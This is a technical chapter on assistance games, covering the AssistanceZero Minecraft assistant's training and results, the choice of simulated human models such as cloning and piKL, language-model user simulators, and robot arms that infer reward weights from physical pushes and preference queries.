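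The correlations also matter for learning. When the person leaves a gap in one of the three cells, the assistant should infer that the other two are meant to be solid. AssistanceZero doesn't store this rule in its belief, but its network can learn it from the training houses and apply it when it next reads the history. In one of the videos that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks and the assistant helps to remove the rest, which suggests that the network does learn and apply such correlations.

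AssistanceZero calculates the reward by averaging over the block types, without sampling a house, and predicts the person's behaviour with a separate network head. Sampling one goal for each simulation, as POMCP does, would work badly here because a house sampled cell by cell would be a jumble that no person would build.

The helper in *MindZero* (2026) instead keeps several weighted hypotheses about the whole goal. This preserves the correlations, but the test task is much smaller. The person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. If the goal were a house of several hundred cells, a few hypotheses would probably all be wrong somewhere.

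### The loss and the training loop

After collecting some episodes, AssistanceZero adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five terms, averaged over the recorded steps:

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 D_{KL}\big(\pi^{MCTS} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V(h) - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta \mid h) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, p_{old}(\theta \mid h)\big) - \lambda_5 \log p(a^H \mid h) \end{aligned}$$

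D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. G is the discounted reward that the players earned from that step on.

| Term | What it trains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | the policy head, to match the search's choices | 1 |
| λ₂ | the value head, to match the reward earned | 0.01 |
| λ₃ | the reward-parameter head, to predict the true house | 3 |
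| λ₄ | the same head, to stay near its earlier predictions | rises from 0 to 30 |
| λ₅ | the person's-action head, to predict what she did | 1 |

The λ₃ term replaces Bayes' rule. Suppose that stone was correct in 70% of the training moments that look alike to the network. Predicting 0.7 for stone then gives the lowest average loss. With enough varied examples, the head's output for each cell approaches the probability that Bayes' rule would give. No one has to write down a prior over houses or a formula for the person's behaviour, because the training episodes supply both. But if real players behave differently from the simulated one, the probabilities will be wrong, just as they are when a designer picks the wrong β.

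A designer can test the network's calibration by checking that about 70% of the blocks given a 70% probability turn out to be correct. Errors near 50% matter most because the expected reward changes sign there, which switches the assistant between building and waiting.

Laidlaw and colleagues added the λ₄ term because the head overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. The training loop suggests why:

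1. Run 256 games in parallel for 64 steps each, using the search to choose the assistant's actions. Then pause them in mid-episode.
2. Store the new steps in a buffer that holds the latest 262,144.
3. Draw 65,536 steps from the buffer, use them to update the network, and resume the games with the new version.

An episode can last 1,500 steps, but the buffer covers only the last 1,024 steps of each one. If few houses are finished early, the network spends a long time learning from the same few hundred houses.

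In a separate test of each component, the full algorithm built 25.2% of the house. Without the λ₄ term it built 18.1%, though the error ranges overlap. Without the LSTM it built −0.6%, doing slightly more damage than good. Memory hurt PPO but was essential for AssistanceZero, perhaps because only AssistanceZero learned to use it.

### What training costs

The loop ran 500 times, for a total of about 8.2 million game steps. At 100 simulations per step, that is about 819 million simulations, most of which required a run of the network. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how long this took or what hardware they used. They say one aim was to create a game in which academic laboratories could afford to train agents, and their simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

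Anyone planning a similar project can estimate the simulation time by measuring how many positions the network evaluates per second. 819 million simulations would take about 23 hours at 10,000 positions per second, or nine and a half days at 1,000. Updating the network takes additional time.

It is also unclear how long the assistant was trained. *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* lists 500 iterations, but its assistant is a saved network numbered 2,000. The assistant may have trained for four times as long as listed, or the number may count something other than iterations.

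The trained assistant takes little computation to run. It runs 20 simulations per action during play, about as many as an NVIDIA GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, can finish in real time. For a computer without a graphics card, the instructions suggest a single simulation, which means the assistant takes its actions straight from the policy head.

### Results with the simulated person

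| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the person takes 42 fewer actions, yet the pair completes more of the house. The share of the house the person builds falls from 71% to about 53%.

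The last row shows that search is useful mainly for training the policy. By the end of training, the policy head has learned what search can contribute, at least at 20 simulations, so turning search off makes no measurable difference. The result also rules out extra computing time per action during the test as the only reason AssistanceZero beat PPO.

It is unclear whether PPO had a fair chance in training. PPO ran for 300 iterations of the same size as AssistanceZero's, or about 4.9 million steps, and used no search. AssistanceZero had about 1.7 times as much experience and used far more computation per step. PPO's problem was that it stopped building, which more training time alone might not have fixed, but the reported results don't include an experiment with equal computation.

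The benefit extends beyond this particular simulated person. An assistant trained for a more capable one, who completes 90% of the house alone, built 26% of the house and reduced her actions from 245 to 179. In a study described later, real players also needed fewer actions with an assistant than alone. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) had already reported success with simulated people.

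### An earlier attempt with two goals

Deep learning had already succeeded in a much smaller assistance game. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained two networks together in a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. The "principal" network stood in for the person and was given the kind to collect. The assistant network had to infer it from the principal's movements. Over ten steps, both networks received +1 for every correct object collected and −1 for every wrong one.

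A principal trained to work alone earned 4.0. With the assistant, the pair earned 4.6, close to the 4.9 they reached when the assistant also knew the goal. The assistant made a larger difference when each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4. The principal then earned 1.2 alone, while the pair earned 3.6, with the assistant collecting nearly all the objects. In one variant, the assistant learned to ask about an object by moving beside it, into the principal's view. The principal took a step closer only if the pair should collect it.

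Woodward and colleagues trained both networks with Q-learning, which, like PPO, learns from rewards without planning ahead. Q-learning probably succeeded here because there were only two goals. An assistant that guesses between two equally likely kinds of object is right half the time, so guessing loses no reward on average (2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0). The assistant can then identify the goal by seeing what the principal collects once. In Minecraft, early guesses lose reward, and each action of the person reveals only a small part of the house.

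Training the two networks together also had a disadvantage, because they developed conventions that a person working with the assistant wouldn't know. In one experiment, both always moved in the same direction on the first step, but the direction differed from one training run to the next.

Ten volunteers tried a version in which the assistant saw images of the grid. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the assistant and its usual partner scored 4.6. In 12% of the games, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. Leaving those games out raised the volunteers' score to 4.7, so the assistant coordinated well with people once it had inferred what they wanted. Training on images was also unstable, and 64% of the runs failed even with the more stable of two methods.

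AssistanceZero trains its assistant with a simulated person, which is based on recordings of real players and stays fixed during training. The two therefore can't invent a code, but the simulated person also never learns to teach the assistant.

### What others have done with the idea

The code, the houses and a trained assistant are public, so the setup is easy to reuse. Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training models on its users' computers, has used it to build a Minecraft assistant called BlockAssist. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant follows the AssistanceZero setup but starts with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each episode, it trains on the user's machine with a recording of their play. Gensyn claims that every block a user places makes the assistant smarter, but the announcement contains no measurements, so it cannot count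 as a replication. Gensyn has since applied the idea to programming with CodeAssist, which learns from whether the user keeps, edits or deletes its output.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) similarly separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which of 30 recipes a person is making, and a tree search over alternating human and robot actions uses the prediction to plan. The network learned from 300,000 valid action sequences and identified the goal correctly in 84% of held-out cases. The score used in planning has separate weights for actions that help with several recipes and for actions that are likely to reveal which one the person is making. AssistanceZero needs no such weights, because information has value in its search only when it leads to more reward later. The 30 recipes are few enough to list, but there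 were so many possible actions that searching every option more than one step ahead was infeasible. A restricted search reached four steps.

Extending the method to language models is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how it could work, but they haven't built it. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. If θ is instead a set of tests for a program, some of which the person can't see, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs she hasn't noticed.

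Most of the algorithm has an obvious counterpart in that setting, but the reward-parameter head does not. A house divides into cells that the network can predict one at a time, and its reward is a sum over those cells, but a request like "make the report suitable for my manager" has no such parts. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* therefore makes a changing set of goals part of the game's definition. It attributes many failures of today's language-model assistants to the fact that they don't reliably track their uncertainty about what the user wants.

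*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps more of the original approach. It fixes a model of the user, treats the rest as a POMDP and expresses θ in ordinary language. The reward in its tasks can vary continuously, so the assistant may do well without knowing exactly what the user wants. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer would improve the result. The paper also assumes that only the assistant acts outside the conversation. This simplifies planning but removes the side-by-side work that the Minecraft game was designed to study.

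An assistant can also be trained without predicting the user's goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a programming assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, using only existing text. They argue that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish tasks themselves when they should leave important decisions to the user. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The method needs no list of goals or belief over them, but it therefore has no explicit estimate of θ that a designer could check or the user could correct.

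## Choosing the model of the person that the robot trains with

An assistant trained in simulation learns to help the simulated person, so it helps real users only to the extent that they behave like that person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero for about 8.2 million game steps, equivalent to roughly 5,500 full-length episodes, but had recorded only 18 episodes of real people. Volunteers could not supply the rest, so a program has to simulate the person.

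In a tabular problem, the designer can write this human model as a formula and check what it predicts in every state. In a larger problem, nobody will check most of the states, and the assistant learns the model's errors too. For example, if the simulated person never removes a misplaced block, the assistant learns nothing when she leaves a block standing, whereas a real person's decision to leave it is evidence that it belongs there. More training doesn't correct this error, because it only fits the assistant more closely to the flawed model.

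### Maximising reward or copying people

One option is to train a program, given θ, to earn the person's reward, and then use it as the model of the person. This requires no recordings, and the program can act sensibly in situations that nobody recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such models, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus a bonus for randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Models like these mispredict people who build inefficiently or care about something that the reward leaves out, a problem discussed in the next section.

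Behaviour cloning instead trains a network on recordings to predict what the person did in each state, so it can pick up habits such as the order in which people build. The player built alone in nine of the 18 Minecraft episodes and had help in the other nine from an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. Because the data came from only five people, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped block types, so that a recording of a stone house could also serve as one of a brick house. They also gave the network a memory, although their definition of the game makes the person's policy depend only on the current state and θ. With memory, the network can use earlier actions to identify what kind of player it is imitating, so one model can cover people of different skill.

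The main weakness of cloning is compounding error. If a cloned model makes an odd move once every 50 actions on average, it has a 98% chance of making at least one while building a house that takes 200 actions. Each odd move leads to a state less like those in the recordings, which makes the model's next prediction less reliable. A person who misplaces a block can see the mistake and fix it, but a model trained on few examples of that mistake may follow it with more bad moves.

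Cloned models can also be weaker than the people they copy because they don't plan. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 that plays clearly below their level, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan either. Models of the weakest players, however, seem to play better than the people they imitate, because averaging over many players removes each one's individual mistakes.

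### Searching for reward while staying close to people

Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. It looks for a policy π that earns a high reward but doesn't stray far from the cloned policy τ. For a single decision, it maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The first term is the expected value of the action. The second is a penalty for differing from the cloned policy, and λ sets its size. The best policy has a simple form:

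$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \tau(a')\,\exp(Q(a')/\lambda)}$$

Suppose the person is standing beside an unfinished wall. The cloned model predicts a 30% chance that they place the next block and a 70% chance that they walk on. Placing the block is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0.

| λ | Probability of placing the block |
|---|---|
| very large | 30% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 1 | 54% |
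| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

With λ = 1, copying the cloned model exactly scores 0.30. Always placing the block earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.20, so it scores −0.20. Placing the block 54% of the time scores 0.42, the highest possible.

If τ gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/λ. piKL can therefore be seen as a Boltzmann model that starts from people's recorded habits instead of random choice. It gives some probability to common actions even if they earn nothing, and little to actions that earn a lot but that no one would consider.

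In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search guided by the cloned policy. This approximately solves the same problem with the divergence reversed, D_KL(τ‖π). The reversal makes little difference here; with λ = 1, the probability in the example becomes 55% instead of 54%. The exploration constant c plays the same role as λ, and a larger c keeps the search closer to the cloned policy. They set c to 30, compared with 1 in the assistant's own search.

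Adding search can even improve predictions. In chess, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly for players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the same kind of search won more than 85% of games against the cloned model alone. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, search with one value of λ predicted moves about as well as cloning but scored 1.4 times as much. Lowering λ makes the simulated players stronger, though less like the recorded ones, so a designer can also vary λ to imitate people of different ability, as *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) does before training a partner for them.

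### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two reward-based models with three cloned models and a piKL version of each cloned model. One cloned model was trained on the episodes played alone, one on those played with an assistant, and one on both.

They measure prediction by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every recorded action a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives each action 1% scores 4.61. They also had every model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with that of the human subjects.

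| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, with assistant | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
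| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

A model that gave each recorded action a probability of about 15% would score 1.89, and one that gave each about 14% would score 1.98. Both scores are good when there are thousands of actions to choose from. The PPO model's score of 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than picking at random from 20,000 actions, which would score 9.9. A likely reason is that many building orders are equally efficient, and PPO learned a few that people don't use.

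The cloned models predict single actions best but leave much of the house unfinished, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. piKL-combined predicts slightly less accurately but builds at nearly a human pace. That pace is partly due to tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose c while looking at these same columns. At c = 10, the model built 39% of the house in three minutes, much faster than people. At c = 50, its cross-entropy fell to 1.91, but it built only 65% of the house in ten minutes.

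The second column shows a weakness of piKL. With an assistant present, its cross-entropy rises from 1.98 to 2.20, while the combined cloned model's rises only from 1.89 to 1.99. This may be because piKL's search plans as though the other player will do nothing. A real person who sees the assistant building the roof will probably work elsewhere.

Anyone who repeats the comparison should know that tree search can make the cross-entropy infinite. It gives zero probability to any action it never tried, and a single recorded action with zero probability is enough to cause the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by using a formula for the policy that the search would approach after unlimited simulations, because that policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

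### Testing an assistant on people it did not train with

A human model can look good on both measures and still produce a poor assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ran a cross-play test. They trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then paired every assistant with all eight models for 100 episodes per pair. An assistant that has only learned the quirks of its own training partner should do badly with the others.

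Most assistants reduced the number of actions the person took without reducing the share of the house completed. Those trained with piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. These two reward-based models finish about 80% of a house in three minutes, so they probably gave their assistants little chance to learn how to help a slower builder.

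The test is easy to run, but the eight human models it uses are not independent. Six come from recordings of the same five people, so an assistant could pass with all six models and still fail with someone else who builds differently. Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL-combined assistant in their later study with human players.

### Partners that have never met a person

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence on training without human data. It first explains why programs trained against copies of themselves can beat people at Go. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. A program that plans for a perfect opponent, and would earn 3 against one, might get 7 if the opponent slips. When the players share a reward, assuming a perfect partner is risky. In a second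 example, the program picks a branch that would earn 8 with a perfect partner but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the partner makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. They split their recordings of human pairs into two halves and cloned a human model from each. One model served as the training partner, and the other stood in for a new person during testing. This split is worth copying, because testing an assistant with its own training partner will overstate how well it works with new people.

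Programs trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other programs, did very well together but much worse with the simulated person. A program trained with the cloned human model did better with the simulated person. It learned best when it started with copies of itself and gradually switched to that model.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of partner. The partner trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to their partners, which the cloned model couldn't do. In one kitchen, players learned to keep out of the way of a partner that always took the same route to the serving counter.

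The same experiments show the danger of relying too heavily on a model. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed nearly optimal actions for a given human model. It did well with the exact model of its partner, but with the model cloned from the other half of the data, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Both models came from the same pool of players, so even a modest error was enough to break a planner that relied entirely on the model's predictions.

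Cloned partners could help only because they behave more randomly, which exposes the program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, because training with a varied population should then have had the same benefit and didn't, but they don't rule it out.

Both players in their Overcooked study know the reward, so it tests coordination, not inference of θ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) comes closer to an assistance game, with a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of programs, but no human data, ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The pool covered different ways of making onion soup efficiently but included no program with a preference for tomatoes. The paper instead trains the agent with partners that have a range of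 preferences, including some that earn less under the game's official reward.

### When the robot expects to be taught

A designer also has to decide whether the simulated person teaches. Milli and Dragan proved that a pragmatic robot with a literal person is the worst of the four pairings. They then tested the pairings on demonstrations by 60 people in a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half the instructions were only to score points. The other half added that a learner would watch the person's path and then play on a different grid, and that the person would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

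As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were only playing. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the teachers weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When they simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

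*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, described earlier, replies that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to the person even when its model of her is wrong. In the block-building task, that could make up for a poor start. If 20% of people want the wide shape and nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot succeeds 60% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the literal robot. But if people repeat a first move that worked and change one that failed, the pragmatic robot succeeds every time from the second attempt on, while the literal robot stays at 80%. The two have the same overall success rate after two attempts, and the pragmatic robot is ahead after three.

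This calculation assumes that people learn from a single failure, which nobody has tested in that task. Milli and Dragan's participants had no chance to learn the robots' convention, because the robots interpreted their demonstrations afterwards. Their result is therefore the better guide for a robot that meets each user once, or whose first mistake could do serious harm. Lazarski and Fisac's argument is more relevant to a robot that someone uses every day and whose mistakes she can see and undo.

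A cloned model partly avoids the choice, because it copies the mixture of teaching and plain building in the recordings. With recordings of only five people, though, that mixture may be far from typical.

### Why the best predictor may not be the best choice

Milli and Dragan also tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model, a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the teachers' actions far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They used a small example to show that a model that predicts people's actions better can make the robot worse at inferring the reward.

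Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B, and three possible actions. In nine recordings, people with goal A took action 1 twice and action 2 once. People with goal B took action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models agree about goal A and disagree about goal B:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
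| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the recordings exactly and makes them four times as probable as the second does. But it gives action 2 the same probability under both goals, so a robot that sees action 2 learns nothing. The probability it gives to all nine true goals together is (1/2)³, or 0.125. With the second model, action 2 points to goal B, which is right in two of the three cases, and the probability rises to 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

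The difference is small, but it means that a designer can't choose a human model by cross-entropy alone. A designer who has recordings with known goals can run the robot's belief update on them and measure how much probability it gives the true goal. In Minecraft, the designer would compare the predicted blocks with the house that each player was building.

### Language models as simulated people

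For an assistant that works through conversation, the obvious substitute for a person is a language model told to act as a user. It is inexpensive to run and can discuss almost any task, but in recent comparisons, these simulated users have differed consistently from real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared users simulated by 31 language models with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. Models asked to rate the conversations also often gave higher marks than people did.

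*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users across 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real user behaviours and produced others that real users don't show. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap. This is similar to training a robot with several human models, and it is useful only if the simulators have different faults.

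Another remedy, similar to behaviour cloning, is to train a language model on real users' side of conversations instead of prompting an assistant to play a user. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues did this and found that the assistants they tested performed substantially worse with the more realistic users. This suggests that overly helpful simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses.

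These studies mainly concern simulators used to evaluate assistants. Training with such simulators could cause more trouble, because the assistant would adapt to their faults. A simulated user who volunteers everything at the start gives the assistant little reason to learn to ask questions. The assistant may also learn to assume that a user who doesn't mention something doesn't want it. It would then misread a real user who forgot to mention something, just as a pragmatic robot misreads a literal person.

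## Approximating the robot's beliefs in continuous control

A Minecraft player chooses among thousands of separate actions, but someone working beside a robot arm can push it in any direction with any force, and the arm's joints can take any angle within their range. No program can list all these states and actions, and the arm has to respond while the person is still touching it. Researchers who work on arms and vehicles therefore simplify the reward, the likelihood and the belief, and each simplification can fail in a different way.

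### Scoring whole movements

A trajectory ξ is the sequence of positions and velocities from the start of a movement to its end. The designer picks a few features, such as a cup's height above the table or its distance from a person, and adds up each one along the trajectory to get a list of totals, Φ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of these totals:

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The reward parameters θ are now the weights. With three features, the belief covers three numbers, however many joints the arm has. But the designer has to assume that some set of weights describes what the person wants.

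The Boltzmann model carries over to whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{\int e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\tilde\xi)}\, d\tilde\xi}$$

The numerator is easy to compute. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory the arm could have taken. If a seven-joint arm moves in 100 steps and each joint has only ten positions, there are 10⁷⁰⁰ trajectories. Tabular dynamic programming can compute such a sum without visiting every trajectory, but it needs a table of states. With ten positions and ten velocities per joint, that table would have 10¹⁴ entries.

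The robot can't drop the denominator, because it depends on θ. Doubling the weights increases the numerator for every trajectory with a positive score, so a robot that ignored the denominator would conclude that larger weights are always more likely.

| Substitute | What the robot computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | the sum over some example movements | movements unlike the examples |
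| Laplace approximation | the sum near one trajectory, as the area under a bell curve | good movements elsewhere |
| Particles | a probability for each of, say, 1,000 weight vectors | weights that no particle is near |
| Single running estimate | only the most probable weights | how uncertain it is |

If each answer from the person rules out half of the particles, only about one of the original 1,000 is left after ten answers. The robot therefore has to draw new particles as it learns, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move randomly through the possible weights and spend more time where the belief is high.

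### From a push to a new set of weights

Most controllers treat a push on the arm as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue that people push because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about θ.

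The full problem is a POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state. For a seven-joint arm and three features, the state has 17 dimensions: seven positions, seven velocities and three weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer journal version, that recent solvers couldn't find an exact solution within one second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. They use QMDP instead, so the robot learns from pushes but never acts to prompt them.

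The robot starts with the trajectory ξ_R that is best under its current weights. A push at one moment doesn't show the whole movement the person has in mind, so the robot spreads it along the path:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

U_H contains the push at the current step and zeros elsewhere, μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A links neighbouring points. A common choice of A penalises changes in velocity. With this choice, if a path has fixed ends and three points between them, pushing the middle point down by 1 cm moves the points on either side down by 0.5 cm. Without A, the path would have a kink where the person touched the arm.

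The likelihood now compares the intended trajectory ξ_H with the alternatives, and a penalty λ reflects the effort of pushing:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2}}{\int e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) - \lambda\|\xi-\xi_R\|^2}\,d\xi}$$

Laplace's method replaces the curve under the integral with a bell curve centred on ξ_R, whose area has a formula. The denominator becomes roughly a constant times exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)), which leaves

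$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx e^{\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)) - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2}$$

The approximation is best near the robot's current weights, because ξ_R is the best trajectory only for those. It also makes the logarithm of the likelihood a straight line in θ, so the data alone would favour infinitely large weights. A bell-shaped prior around the starting weights θ̂⁰, with variance α, prevents this. After several pushes, the most probable weights maximise

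$$\sum_\tau \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_R^\tau)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\hat\theta^0\|^2$$

The penalty λ has dropped out because it doesn't involve θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule that the robot can apply after each push:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t)-\Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

The robot raises a feature's weight if that feature's total is higher on the intended trajectory than on the planned one. Suppose the features are closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, the weights are (0, 0.5), and α is 0.1. A downward push raises closeness by 4 but also tilts the cup, lowering uprightness by 1. The new weights are (0.4, 0.4). The robot then plans a new path and follows it without further help.

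Tracking a single estimate takes much less computation than tracking a full belief, and in one simulation it performed only slightly worse. Losey and colleagues compared it with a robot that tracked a full belief and also planned with QMDP, and the normalised regret was 0.62 with the estimate and 0.55 with the belief. However, that task had only one unknown weight with two possible values, because tracking the full belief takes too much computation on larger problems. The estimate also doesn't include a measure of uncertainty, so the robot can't use it to decide when to ask a question.

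### What happened when people pushed the arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high in another, and carried it over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with a learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control.

With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's movement was closer to the one they wanted (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they also rated it higher for understanding (5.1 versus 1.7) and collaboration (4.8 versus 1.8), but not for predictability (4.7 versus 4.9). One person said that after a hard push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

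The study shows that, under favourable conditions, people can teach a robot arm by pushing it. All ten participants had technical backgrounds and had just watched the movement they were supposed to produce. The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, and the designers had already given it the right feature.

With more features, accidental changes like the tilted cup become a problem. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example above, the weights would become (0.4, 0.5), and the robot would still value an upright cup. A simulated person with noisy, biased pushes had to correct this robot in an average of 3.6 time steps, compared with 5.2 when every push changed all the weights.

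Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. When two weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only the table weight was wrong, the overall result was about the same, because one-at-a-time updates kept the cup weight more accurate but estimated the table weight less accurately. Updating one weight at a time caused fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but it didn't significantly reduce the time or force people needed. It therefore seems most useful when several things need correcting and people tend to disturb one while fixing another.

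### Asking which movement the person prefers

Pushing the robot requires the person to notice a problem and know how to fix it. With a comparison query, the robot shows two movements and the person picks one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used such queries to learn how people want a car to drive. Their program generated the pairs, and in simulation it learned faster than programs that didn't choose or didn't generate their queries.

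Write ψ for Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B), the difference between the two lists of feature totals. The usual model of the person's answer is logistic:

$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\cdot\psi}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. The person chooses between two movements instead of among all possible movements, so the sum that made pushes difficult to handle has only two terms.

Suppose the robot considers the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely, and the person chooses A. If ψ is (1, −1), the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.27, so the belief in (1, 0) rises to 0.73. If ψ is (5, −5), that belief rises to 0.99. The second question is better because the two movements differ more, so the answer is more reliable.

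Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by "volume removal". Before the robot rescales its belief to add up to one, each answer shrinks it, and this rule picks the question that should shrink it most. If P(q) is the predicted probability of answer q, averaged over the belief, the score is

$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

The alternative is information gain, which subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from the robot's:

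$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q \mid \theta)\big]$$

H is entropy in bits. It is 1 when the answer is equally likely to be A or B, and 0 when the answer is certain.

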